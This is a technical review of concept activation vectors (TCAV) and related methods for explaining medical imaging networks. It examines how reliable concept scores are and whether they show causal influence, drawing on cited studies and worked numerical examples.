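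A model can also pass an accuracy test but not help in practice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest and gave no explanations. On recorded calls, it detected more cases than human dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts didn't identify significantly more cases than those who worked alone. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have made them reluctant to trust it. Poor training and false alarms are also possible reasons, and nobody has studied which was responsible. The trial shows that validation has to include the people who use the model, but it is weak evidence that explanations would have helped.

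### From explanation to verification

Afroogh and colleagues want researchers to stop explaining black boxes to users and concentrate on verification, in which qualified experts test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Experts would agree on tests for each field, certify the models that pass, and record how accurate the predictions are in different settings. Patients would rely on the results as they rely on paracetamol, which doctors have used for decades without fully understanding how it works.

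The comparison with paracetamol supports careful testing, but a tablet is much the same in every hospital, while a network may receive images from an unfamiliar scanner. Rudin notes that new X-ray equipment can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. Certification would therefore have to continue after a hospital starts using the model. Afroogh and colleagues also acknowledge that expert panels could be slow or biased, and that powerful interests could gain control of them.

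Afroogh and colleagues add a logical argument against explanations that use a second model. If the second model is completely faithful, it makes the black box interpretable and the second model unnecessary. If it isn't, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two differ, and so on without end. This argument is less convincing, because people can test an incomplete explanation or a TCAV result directly on the original network. Afroogh and colleagues would still keep tools for analysing models, as long as developers use them for tasks such as debugging and nobody presents the results to users as reasons for a decision.

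Their proposal does not resolve the disagreement with Rudin about whether a well-tested black box is acceptable. The philosopher Grote compares explanation, validation and interpretable design for medical AI, and considers interpretable design the most promising.

### What would count against this view

Rudin writes that she has never found a high-stakes task that needed a black box. A medical imaging task on which black boxes were clearly more accurate than serious attempts at interpretable models would be evidence against her view. She suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Such reports would help to settle the question. The ReCAP results don't settle it, because Nahiduzzaman and colleagues compared concept-based methods only with one another.

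The strongest evidence against Ghassemi and colleagues would be trials showing that doctors make better decisions with a model and its explanations than with the model alone, especially when the model is wrong. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) found that such studies are still scarce. In research on chronic kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found no study that had thoroughly tested its explanations with clinicians. The benefit of explanations is therefore unproven, though the lack of studies doesn't show that explanations fail.

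Researchers could also test TCAV on many medical networks built to use or ignore particular signs, and report how often it correctly identifies which signs each network uses. A low error rate on realistic images would answer the objection that nobody knows how reliable these explanations are. To justify decisions about individual patients, researchers would need to show a similarly low error rate for a version of TCAV that works on one patient at a time.

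## Whether the vector stands for the concept on its label

A high TCAV score for "microaneurysms" is informative only if the vector represents microaneurysms. The vector depends on the concept examples, the comparison examples and the calculation that turns them into a direction, and any of these can make it represent something else.

Analysts usually rely on CAV accuracy to check that a vector stands for the concept on its label. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much this accuracy proves, using a ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. For each object, they trained a classifier on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second classifier, using as its "concept examples" 50 other pictures that the first had wrongly labelled as containing the object. Although the second classifier had never seen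 the object, it averaged 74% accuracy on new pictures, half of which contained the object, compared with 81% for the first classifier.

The two vectors for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur together. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary vector's accuracy comes from things that accompany the object. The similarity is partly a result of the method, though, because the first classifier selected the second one's examples. Some of those examples may also have shown something similar to the object, such as a donkey instead of a horse. The experiment doesn't measure how much of an ordinary vector is wrong, but it does show that a vector can be 74% accurate without a single example of the concept. The vectors for clinical signs in the melanoma audit were at most 75% accurate.

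### The same concept from two photo collections

In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed vectors for the same concepts from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103). The network was the same each time, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the collections. These are the results for five of them, chosen at random, and the average for all 32:

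| Concept | Area under the curve, ADE20k vector | Area under the curve, Pascal vector | Cosine similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Box | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.086 |
| Pole | 0.890 | 0.793 | 0.059 |
| Bag | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.006 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Average of 32 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

The ADE20k and Pascal vectors for "rock" can both be used to identify rocks accurately, but they are almost perpendicular. The average similarity corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. A network could respond strongly to a step along one vector and not at all to a step along the other, so two analysts using different datasets could reach different conclusions about how rocks affect the network's output.

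Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the collections do. For example, 12% of the Pascal pictures contain a dog, compared with 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. They compared the vectors rather than the TCAV scores, so we don't know how often the scores would have disagreed. When they used a simpler method, which represents each class as a weighted sum of concepts, the explanations did change with the collection. "Dog" was one of the most important concepts for cornfields with Pascal, but not with ADE20k.

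One recommendation is to use concept examples that resemble the network's training data, which is difficult for a hospital if the seller doesn't disclose that data. Even then, the hospital could compute the vectors from two collections of examples and check whether the results agree. The AiTiALVSD study took its nine ECG concepts from one public collection, so repeating the analysis with a second would be a useful test of its scores.

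### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

When we say that a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, we seem to assume that it can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore argue that a concept should be easier to learn than the class it explains. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of a ResNet18. They measured performance by normalised average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above those without it. This measure allows a fair comparison between rare and common things.

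The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that one method used to explain it scored between 9.6% (screen door) and 39.9% (toilet). The melanoma audit seems to have had the same problem, since its network recognised melanoma well but the vectors recognised the clinical signs poorly.

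A network can combine several weak clues into a good prediction, so Ramaswamy and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. If five independent signs each indicate the right diagnosis 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore depend on signs that it detects badly. But a vector that can barely detect a sign is still weak evidence about that sign, even if the network depends on it.

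People who read an explanation must also be able to recognise its concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each person ten pictures. Some people marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. Their marks determined a score for each of four classes, and the researchers counted the highest-scoring class as the person's prediction of the network's answer. Another group saw example pictures of each class instead of concepts.

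| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 seconds | 27.5 seconds | 46.2 seconds | 11.6 seconds |
| Correct predictions of the network's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people shown more concepts took longer and missed more of them. They did little better than people who saw only examples. When the researchers asked participants how many concepts an explanation should have, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. They therefore recommend a limit of 32.

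That limit reflects what people without much knowledge of machine learning preferred. Nobody measured how well they recognised more than 32 concepts, and doctors might cope with more signs in their own specialty. The medical TCAV studies described above used 15 concepts or fewer, so the limit hardly affects them. It is more worrying that people missed more than a quarter of the concepts even when they had only eight to look for, mostly everyday objects. If a reader and the person who labelled the examples disagree about what counts as an irregular streak, the vector can match its label for only one of them.

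### What the concept is compared with

A CAV points away from the comparison examples as well as towards the concept examples. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) expresses this mathematically by treating the CAV as a random vector, because a different sample of pictures would have given the analyst a slightly different vector.

Suppose the activations of concept pictures have the average μ₂ and the covariance Σ₂, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The comparison pictures have the average μ₁ and the covariance Σ₁. The analyst draws n₂ concept examples and n₁ comparison examples. For the difference-of-means vector w,

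average of w = μ₂ − μ₁

covariance of w = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

The covariance has this form because averaging n independent examples divides the covariance of a single example by n, and subtracting one independent average from another adds their covariances.

The vector depends as much on the comparison pictures as on the concept pictures. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, the concept examples averaged (3, 2) and the comparison examples averaged (1, 2), which gave the vector (2, 0). If the analyst had kept the same concept examples but used comparison examples that averaged (2, 0), the vector would have been (1, 2), which points 63 degrees away from the original.

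Collecting more pictures wouldn't help the vector match its label, because as n₁ and n₂ grow, the covariance shrinks and the vector converges to μ₂ − μ₁, whether or not that is the direction the analyst wanted. The vector's dependence on both sets of pictures also explains why, in the melanoma audit, vectors for opposite signs could become similar when they shared the "absent" comparison pictures. A more accurate label would name both sets, for example "irregular streaks compared with no streaks".

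Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of comparison examples "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work has largely overlooked its influence. To illustrate the worst case, they manipulated a vector for a small image network so that the sensitivities of three classes shifted in directions they chose. The attack shows that someone who wanted a particular result could get it without changing the network. It doesn't show how much ordinary choices affect TCAV scores, because an honest analyst wouldn't manipulate the vector this way.

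### Separating a concept and adding it

Even with ideal examples, a classifier can give the wrong vector. TCAV needs the direction in which the activations move when the concept is added to a picture. The classifier is trained to separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it, and the direction that does this best may be different.

Suppose a layer has two activations, (s + d, d). Here s is 1 if a clinical sign is present and −1 if it is absent, and d is the brightness of the photograph, which has nothing to do with the sign. The first activation responds to both the sign and the brightness, and the second responds only to the brightness. A classifier can recover s perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first:

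(s + d) − d = s

The classifier's weights are therefore (1, −1). But if the sign appears and the brightness stays the same, the activations move from (−1 + d, d) to (1 + d, d). Only the first number changes, so the concept direction is (1, 0). The classifier gives the second activation a negative weight to cancel out the brightness, not because the sign makes photographs darker.

Now suppose the class logit equals the second activation, so it depends on brightness and not on the sign. Its gradient is (0, 1).

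| | Separating direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vector before scaling to length 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Conceptual sensitivity | −0.71 | 0 |
| Apparent influence of the sign | Negative | None |
| CAV accuracy if d has a standard deviation of 2 | 100% | 69% |

The separating direction gives the wrong answer for every picture, and its TCAV score is 0. Since the vector would hardly change with new comparison examples, this score would pass the significance test. The estimated concept direction would tilt slightly up or down from one sample to the next, so its score would be 1 in about half the runs and 0 in the rest, and the test would correctly find no effect. CAV accuracy would favour the wrong vector, because the classifier is better at telling whether the sign is present. (The 69% assumes that brightness follows a bell curve centred on zero.)

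This example uses the same directions as one in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), which builds on earlier work on brain imaging. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, co-wrote the 2017 paper. Kindermans and colleagues point out that the unrelated variation largely determines the classifier's weights. If the activations were (s + 2d, d), the classifier would need the weights (1, −2) to cancel the brightness, although the concept direction would still be (1, 0).

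### How much the difference of means helps

*Navigating Neural Space* (final version 2025) proposes the difference of means as a solution. It uses a regression to predict each activation from the label, which is 1 for concept examples and 0 for comparison examples, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activations. The slope of the regression is the activation's covariance with the label divided by the label's variance. With these labels, it equals the average activation for the concept examples minus the average for the comparison examples. In the brightness example, d cancels out if the two sets of photographs are equally bright on average, which leaves (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling.

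The method also avoids a problem with scale. If one activation's values are multiplied by a thousand, the concept moves it a thousand times as far, and the difference of means grows by the same factor. A logistic regression without a penalty on large weights would instead give that activation a thousandth of its former weight.

Adding such a penalty can bring a classifier's vector closer to the difference of means. Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression, a common linear method, gives nearly the same direction when the penalty is strong and the two sets are the same size. Two analysts who both report "a linear classifier" may therefore have quite different vectors because they chose different penalties.

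*Navigating Neural Space* tested which vectors were right by showing a network the same pictures with and without a concept. The researchers added timestamps to skin pictures, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and swapped body parts on artificial birds. The change in activations gave the true concept direction for each picture. In the VGG16 network, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the classifiers' vectors were, at all 13 convolutional layers and for all three kinds of picture, although the classifiers separated the examples better.

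They also tested TCAV scores on the birds. Each of the ten species had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part. The scores should therefore have been far from 0.5. With the difference of means, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. The classifier vectors fell short, though most had a CAV accuracy above 90%. All the methods did equally well in a third network, ResNet18. However, this measure ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so it can't detect a vector that points the wrong way.

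The largest gains came from removing shortcuts. The researchers trained networks on skin pictures in which only melanomas had timestamps, and on hand X-rays in which only one age group had brightened pictures. They then trained the networks further with a penalty on their sensitivity to the shortcut's vector. If the vector is wrong, this penalises the wrong thing. The table shows accuracy on test pictures that all contained the shortcut:

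| Network | Skin pictures: uncorrected | Support vector machine | Difference of means | Hand X-rays: uncorrected | Support vector machine | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 69% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 68% | 71% | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 72% | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 61% | 73% | 38% | 48% | 61% |

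The difference of means did at least as well as the support vector machine in every case. The improvement was 33 percentage points for VGG16 on skin pictures, with little loss of accuracy on pictures without timestamps, but it was much smaller in most other cases. With a real shortcut, sticking plasters in skin pictures, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other in all four networks. The plasters had little effect on most of the networks to begin with, so there was little to correct.

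Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried both kinds of vector when they compared methods for removing shortcuts, and report that the difference of means usually worked better. One of their networks sorted microscope images of ovarian follicles by maturity, with follicle size as a shortcut. Its accuracy, averaged over small and large follicles at each stage, was 72.5% before correction. It rose to 76.6% when they removed the support vector machine's direction from the activations, and to 81.1% when they used the difference of means with otherwise identical settings.

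The follicle result is a single comparison on about 150 test pictures. The support vector machine had done better on the validation pictures, so a developer who relied on them would have chosen the worse vector. In most of Delzer and Bender's other experiments, each rare combination of class and shortcut had only eight training pictures. They warn that so few examples can produce a vector that misses the shortcut's direction or includes features the network should be using.

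### What else differs between the pictures

The difference of means removes unrelated variation only if that variation has the same average in both sets. Suppose photographs with the clinical sign are also brighter, perhaps because a specialist clinic took them with a better camera. The brightness d averages 1 in the concept examples and 0 in the comparison examples. The average activations are (2, 1) for the concept examples and (−1, 0) for the comparison examples, and their difference is (3, 1).

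If the logit still depends only on brightness, the sensitivity along this vector is 0.32 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1. The separating direction is still (1, −1), which gives a sensitivity of −0.71 and a score of 0. The sign has no effect on the logit, but the first score implies that it consistently raises the logit and the second that it consistently lowers it. Larger sets of pictures would make both wrong results more stable without correcting them.

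The experiments with timestamps and brightened X-rays largely avoided this problem because the researchers added the concepts themselves, so little else should have differed between the two sets. Clinical signs rarely occur alone, so a difference-of-means vector for one sign can still partly represent others. *Navigating Neural Space* leaves the separation of correlated concepts to future research.

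Choosing better examples can remove some of the differences between the two sets. Delzer and Bender take both sets from a single class when they compute a vector for a shortcut. If the pictures with rulers mostly showed melanomas and those without mostly showed harmless moles, the vector for "ruler" would partly represent melanoma. Using only melanomas prevents this, but the ones photographed beside a ruler may still be larger than the rest. Comparing pictures with edited copies of themselves would remove the difference in size, but it is hard to add irregular streaks to a mole without changing anything else about it.

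## Whether a high score shows that the model uses the concept

Suppose an analyst has a good vector for a clinical sign. People can still draw three quite different conclusions from it:

- The layer encodes the sign. Its activations contain enough information to recognise it.
- The output is sensitive to the vector. A small step along it changes the class logit.
- The sign causes the prediction. Adding it to a picture, with everything else unchanged, would change the network's output.

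A CAV's accuracy is evidence that the network encodes a concept, and the TCAV score summarises how sensitive the network's predictions are to changes along the CAV. Neither measures the effect of the sign itself on the predictions, though readers often take a high score as a measure of that effect. Kim and colleagues invite this reading when they write that TCAV quantifies how far a concept is "important to a classification result". Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, showed TCAV scores to five gastroenterologists. One found the scores useful for judging a causal question, whether the network pays attention to the "right" patterns.

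A classifier may accurately recognise a property from a network's activations even though the network's later layers never use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, points out. Kim, Kim and colleagues (not the TCAV team) tested this on 230,697 chest X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026). They trained linear classifiers to recognise patient characteristics from the networks' activations. They then removed each characteristic's linear signal and measured how much worse a retrained classifier became at detecting ten findings, such as pneumonia. The patient's sex was easy to recognise, with an area under the curve of 0.942, but removing it lowered the area under the curve for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to recognise (0.774), yet removing it caused the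 largest drop, 0.018.

The removal was only linear, and a non-linear classifier could still recognise sex almost perfectly afterwards. The researchers also call their measure associational rather than causal. Still, the results show that how easily something can be recognised in a layer is a poor guide to how much the predictions depend on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits this distinction to earlier researchers, who removed information from language models and measured whether the models' behaviour changed.

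TCAV should avoid this problem, because it uses the gradient of the logit. If the network doesn't use a sign, a step in the sign's direction shouldn't change the logit. But this holds only if the vector contains nothing else that the network uses.

### A network that ignores pigment

A hypothetical layer has two activations. The first is 1 if a mole has an irregular pigment pattern and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if there is surgical ink on the skin and 0 if there isn't. The melanoma logit is twice the second activation, so the pigment pattern has no effect on it.

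An analyst wants to know whether the network uses the pigment pattern, and collects pictures with and without it. Doctors mark suspicious moles more often, so ink appears in 60% of the concept examples and 20% of the comparison examples. The difference-of-means method gives

(1, 0.6) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.4)

Scaling this to length 1 gives the CAV (0.93, 0.37). The gradient of the logit is (0, 2) for every picture, so every picture has the same conceptual sensitivity:

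S = 0 × 0.93 + 2 × 0.37 = 0.74

The TCAV score for "irregular pigment" is therefore 1, the highest possible.

| Claim | Evidence | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The layer encodes the pigment pattern | CAV accuracy is 100% | Yes |
| The logit is sensitive to the vector labelled "pigment" | The TCAV score is 1 | Yes |
| The pigment pattern causes the prediction | Adding the pattern to a picture changes the logit by 0 | No |

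The calculation contains no mistake. The vector is entangled with ink, in Nicolson and colleagues' sense, and the network responds to the ink.

The significance test doesn't detect this. Suppose each run uses 50 new comparison pictures. The share with ink will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The sign of the sensitivity would reverse only if the share rose from 20% to more than 60%, about seven standard deviations. All 500 runs will therefore score 1, and the test will reject an average score of 0.5 as strongly as it can. A comparison with 30 random vectors gives the same result, since about half of them score 0 and half score 1.

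Pfau and colleagues' permutation test would reject the pigment vector, but it would also reject a vector for ink, which is the only thing the network uses. Only a weighted sum follows this layer, so every shuffled vector scores 0 or 1 too, which is as far from neutral as a score can be.

The score also depends on how the vector is computed. A support vector machine would find (1, 0) here, because pigment alone separates the two sets, and the sensitivity would correctly be zero. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would give some weight to ink. Since TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity, even a tiny positive weight would produce a score of 1. The analyst could also fix the problem by choosing sets with equal shares of inked pictures, but would first have to suspect that ink was affecting the score.

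### The causal concept effect

Many people who read a TCAV score really want to know what would happen to the prediction if the concept were present or absent. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define this quantity. Been Kim, TCAV's first author, is one of them. For a concept C and a network with output f(I) for a picture I, the causal concept effect is

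CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E means the average over pictures. The notation do(C = 1) means putting the concept into each picture and leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from selecting pictures that already have the concept, because those pictures may also differ in other ways.

In the ink example, the causal concept effect on the logit is 0 for irregular pigment and 2 for ink. A simple comparison still suggests that pigment raises the logit by 0.8, because the average logit is 1.2 for pictures with irregular pigment and 0.4 for pictures without it.

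Goyal and colleagues found the same kind of error in trained networks. One network classified pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In its training data, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed a bar from red to green. Colour had a causal effect of zero but a TCAV score of 1.

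They then varied how closely the concept and the class went together. In a second set of pictures, they pasted the same object into photographs of bathrooms and showers:

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Colour of the bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Colour of the bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
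| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The two columns of results use different scales, so a TCAV score of 1.00 beside an effect of 0.58 isn't an error. The problem is in the first row, where a score of 0.76 suggests some influence but there is none.

Goyal and colleagues think the high TCAV score probably came from the correlation between colour and class. Alternatively, a change of colour might shift the logit very slightly in a consistent direction without visibly changing the prediction. TCAV does not measure the size of the shift, so it would still give a high score, and a doctor would be misled under either explanation.

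### What it takes to estimate the effect

Goyal and colleagues could compute the true effects because they had made the pictures themselves. For ordinary photographs, they needed a second version of each picture in which only the concept differed. To produce these, they used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs a picture from the code. They trained it with labels for the concept and the class, so they could keep the code fixed and switch the concept on or off.

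This requires images with reliable concept labels and a generator that can make realistic versions of them. The generator must also change one concept without changing others, which is difficult if the concepts occur together in its training data. It is impossible if two signs exclude each other, because adding one means removing the other.

The estimates depend a lot on the procedure. When Goyal and colleagues generated both pictures of a pair from a random code, they estimated 0.44 for the bars with a true effect of 0.39. When they started from a real picture and generated only the altered version, they got 0.04.

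They suggest two checks for a generator. Switching the class itself, such as turning a 3 into a 7, should have a large effect, and switching a meaningless label assigned by coin toss should have almost none. Their generator passed both checks on coloured digits, with an effect of 0.152 for the class, where the maximum was about 0.2, and 0.003 for the meaningless label. A generator that fails probably gives badly wrong estimates, but one that passes may still be wrong about a particular sign. No statistical test can establish that the generator has separated a concept from everything that occurs with it.

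An analyst also has to decide whether the features a concept affects should change along with it. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) studies a network that rates the attractiveness of faces. Makeup affects how arched a person's eyebrows look and how pointed their nose looks. The estimated effect of makeup was larger when the researchers let these features change with it than when they treated makeup as independent. In medicine, an analyst estimating the effect of inflammation could reasonably add redness alone to a picture, or add redness together with the swelling that usually comes with it, and the two estimates can differ.

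### Tests with edited medical pictures

Some concepts are easy to edit without a generator. Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of the cancerous pictures in a set of lymph node tissue pictures, so that a network would learn to use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test picture by 3%, which is almost invisible, and recorded how much the prediction changed.

At one early layer, TCAV's conceptual sensitivities had no detectable relation to these changes. They correctly predicted which of two pictures would show the larger change only 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. At three later layers, the figure was 68% to 70%. Pfau and colleagues' fixed-step version was right 83% to 92% of the time at the same four layers. The vectors therefore seem to have represented contrast fairly well, and the gradient was probably the weaker part of TCAV.

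TCAV's creators designed it to describe whole classes, so this test is harder than the one they intended. But the TCAV score is a count of these sensitivities, and a count of numbers that don't predict how the network responds is hard to interpret.

TCAV may also miss something that a network uses. Storås and colleagues computed TCAV scores for polyps and medical instruments in their network, which classifies gut pictures. The score for polyps was 1 for abnormal pictures and 0 for normal ones. Instruments had no significant effect, which seemed sensible because they appear in both kinds of picture. But the researchers also grouped pictures by the internal features that contributed most to each prediction. This second method indicated that the network relied on the endoscope's insertion tube when it classified some pictures as normal. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the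 examples of instruments may have shown other tools. The grouping method also leaves the pictures unchanged, so it gives weaker evidence of a cause than editing them would. Still, a developer who saw only the TCAV result would have had little reason to look for the tube.

### An artefact the network never saw

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, looked for false positives by testing networks for shortcuts they couldn't have learned. They trained a network on skin pictures after removing every picture with a visible microscope lens. They added artificial lenses to some of the melanoma pictures used to compute CAVs and TCAV scores. They made nine versions of these pictures, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, and tested the same network with each version.

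The CAV scores for the lens stayed high throughout. A second test used timestamps, which were also absent from training, and a network that had learned the lens as a shortcut. The researchers added timestamps to a growing share of the pictures with lenses. To compare methods, they divided each score by the total for nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, so the average share was 5.6%. The timestamps' share was about 9% with the difference of means, but with ordinary CAVs it varied between 0.5% and 11% from one set of pictures to the next.

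Rane and colleagues treat the true importance of both artefacts as zero, since the network had no chance to learn them. But a network that has never seen a timestamp might still respond to its bright digits as it would to a reflection on the skin. Pasting timestamps into pictures and recording the logits would show whether they affect the output. The swings are more convincing evidence against the scores, because the network was identical each time and its reliance on timestamps couldn't have changed.

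The researchers ran both tests at the network's last two layers, where TCAV scores tend to be 0 or 1. The method might have done better at earlier layers.

Rane and colleagues also made artificial pictures with 100 possible concepts. Only 15 of these affected what appeared in a picture. The other 85 therefore couldn't affect the network, although 60 of them were correlated with one of the 15. They trained 90 networks and compared eight methods on an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. At the two hidden layers they examined, their own method, ICON, had errors of 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of the other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. Most of the other methods' error came from the correlated concepts and from two concepts that affected both the picture and its label.

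This test is less suitable for TCAV than it seems, because the correct answer was the share of a layer's variation that each concept causes, which measures how strongly the layer encodes the concept. Thirteen of the concepts were visible in the pictures but had no influence on the label. They accounted for 72% to 84% of the correct answer at the earlier hidden layer, but only 1% to 2% at the logit. A method that correctly gave these concepts low scores because the network didn't use them would have done badly. The researchers acknowledge that part of the CAVs' error arises because the CAV scores and the correct answer measure different things.

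### How ICON works

Rane and colleagues have an interest in the comparison, since they propose ICON as a replacement for CAVs. Their main idea is to analyse all the concepts together, along with the diagnosis:

1. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly.
2. Remove this pattern from the data and look for the next one, until little shared variation remains.
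3. Within each pattern, give the concept with the largest weight credit for all the variation it can explain. Give each of the others credit only for what it adds.
4. Report the rest of the layer's variation as unexplained.

In the ink example, ICON would still give pigment some credit at the hidden layer, because the layer encodes it. It would give pigment no credit at the logit, because ink alone fully explains the logit. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept from layer to layer instead of relying on one result.

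Giving shared variation to the strongest concept reduces false positives, but it could hide a real influence if a weaker concept is the true cause. In the skin networks, the 18 artefacts and diagnoses explained about 20% or less of the variation at every hidden layer. The method is also observational, so it can't establish causes, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

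They did this for a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON suggested that the network mostly relied on the person's sex. When they retrained it on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The retraining is much better evidence for the shortcut than the ICON score, and an analyst could check a TCAV result the same way.

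### Networks trained to detect known signs

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported the most direct medical test of TCAV so far, using networks that were each trained to detect one known clinical sign. If TCAV works, the sign that a network learned to detect should get the highest score.

They chose four signs that dermatologists use: the pigment network, blood vessels, irregular pigmentation and regression structures (areas where part of the lesion has faded). For each sign, they paired pictures in which it was strong with pictures in which it was weak. The two pictures in a pair had the same diagnosis and similar levels of six other signs, so a network would have to learn the intended sign. For each sign, they trained three ResNet-50s with different random seeds, which set the random choices in training, and one vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches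 and relates them to one another.

TCAV was run on each network in eight settings, covering every combination of two layers, two kinds of concept examples and two groups of test pictures. It passed if the correct sign had the highest average score and its scores differed significantly from those of random vectors in at least six settings.

The rival method, a counterfactual audit, applies Goyal and colleagues' idea with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The researchers raised the setting for one sign from 0 to 1, kept the starting noise and the settings for the other signs fixed, and measured the change in the logit. The method passed if the correct sign had the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of four sets of generated pictures.

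| | TCAV | Counterfactual audit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sign found, all networks | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Correct sign found, ResNet-50s | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct sign found, vision transformers | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Agreement between training seeds | 0.318 | 0.883 |

TCAV failed on only one of the ResNet-50s, a pigmentation network. Its failure on every vision transformer is more worrying, and the study doesn't explain it. One possible cause is that the researchers averaged the activations over the whole picture, whereas this kind of transformer normally makes its final decision from a single summary position. If so, a different implementation might do better. The TCAV code in Captum, a software library for explaining networks, found the correct sign in none of the three networks the researchers tried it on. Almost 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, because it used only the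 later of the two layers.

The agreement figures come from comparing networks of the same design trained with different seeds. A value of 1 means that a method ranked its results in the same order for both networks, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. Low agreement can reflect a real difference between the networks rather than an error. But the audit found similar behaviour in networks for which TCAV gave quite different results.

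### High scores from shuffled labels

Rahman and colleagues also trained a network on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. It could learn nothing useful about melanoma from them, so its concept scores should have been much weaker than those of real melanoma networks. They decided in advance that its largest effect should be less than 0.25 times the typical largest effect for the melanoma networks, but with TCAV it was 0.834 times.

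This probably happened because TCAV counts how often the gradient along the concept vector is positive and ignores its size. The shuffled network's logits hardly varied from picture to picture, but its tiny gradients counted as much as large ones would have. A developer who saw only the TCAV scores might not have noticed that the network had learned nothing about melanoma.

The audit's ratio of 0.023 was well under this test's limit, but the comparison was unfair because it measures changes in the logit, which are bound to be small in a network whose logits barely vary. When the researchers adjusted for this, the ratio rose to 0.47, which is over the limit. The TCAV result comes from a single shuffled network, because the researchers didn't run TCAV on the 17 others they later trained for the audit.

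The audit's passing rule would have wrongly accepted four of the 18 shuffled networks as detectors of irregular pigmentation. Its 16 successes out of 16 are therefore somewhat less impressive, at least for that sign.

### Problems with the rival audit

The audit did not meet the first criterion that Rahman and colleagues set for it. They had trained one of the networks to detect a blue-whitish veil, a hazy area over a mole, but the audit found that the network responded more to blood vessels and pigmentation. The training set combined the quarter of the pictures with the highest veil labels and the quarter with the lowest. Almost no picture had a clear veil, and the two groups differed far more in their blood vessels.

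TCAV passed the same test because its examples of "veil" came from the same labels as the network's training pictures, and so shared the same confusion with blood vessels. Like the vector in the ink example, the "veil" vector could score highly even if the network did not use the veil.

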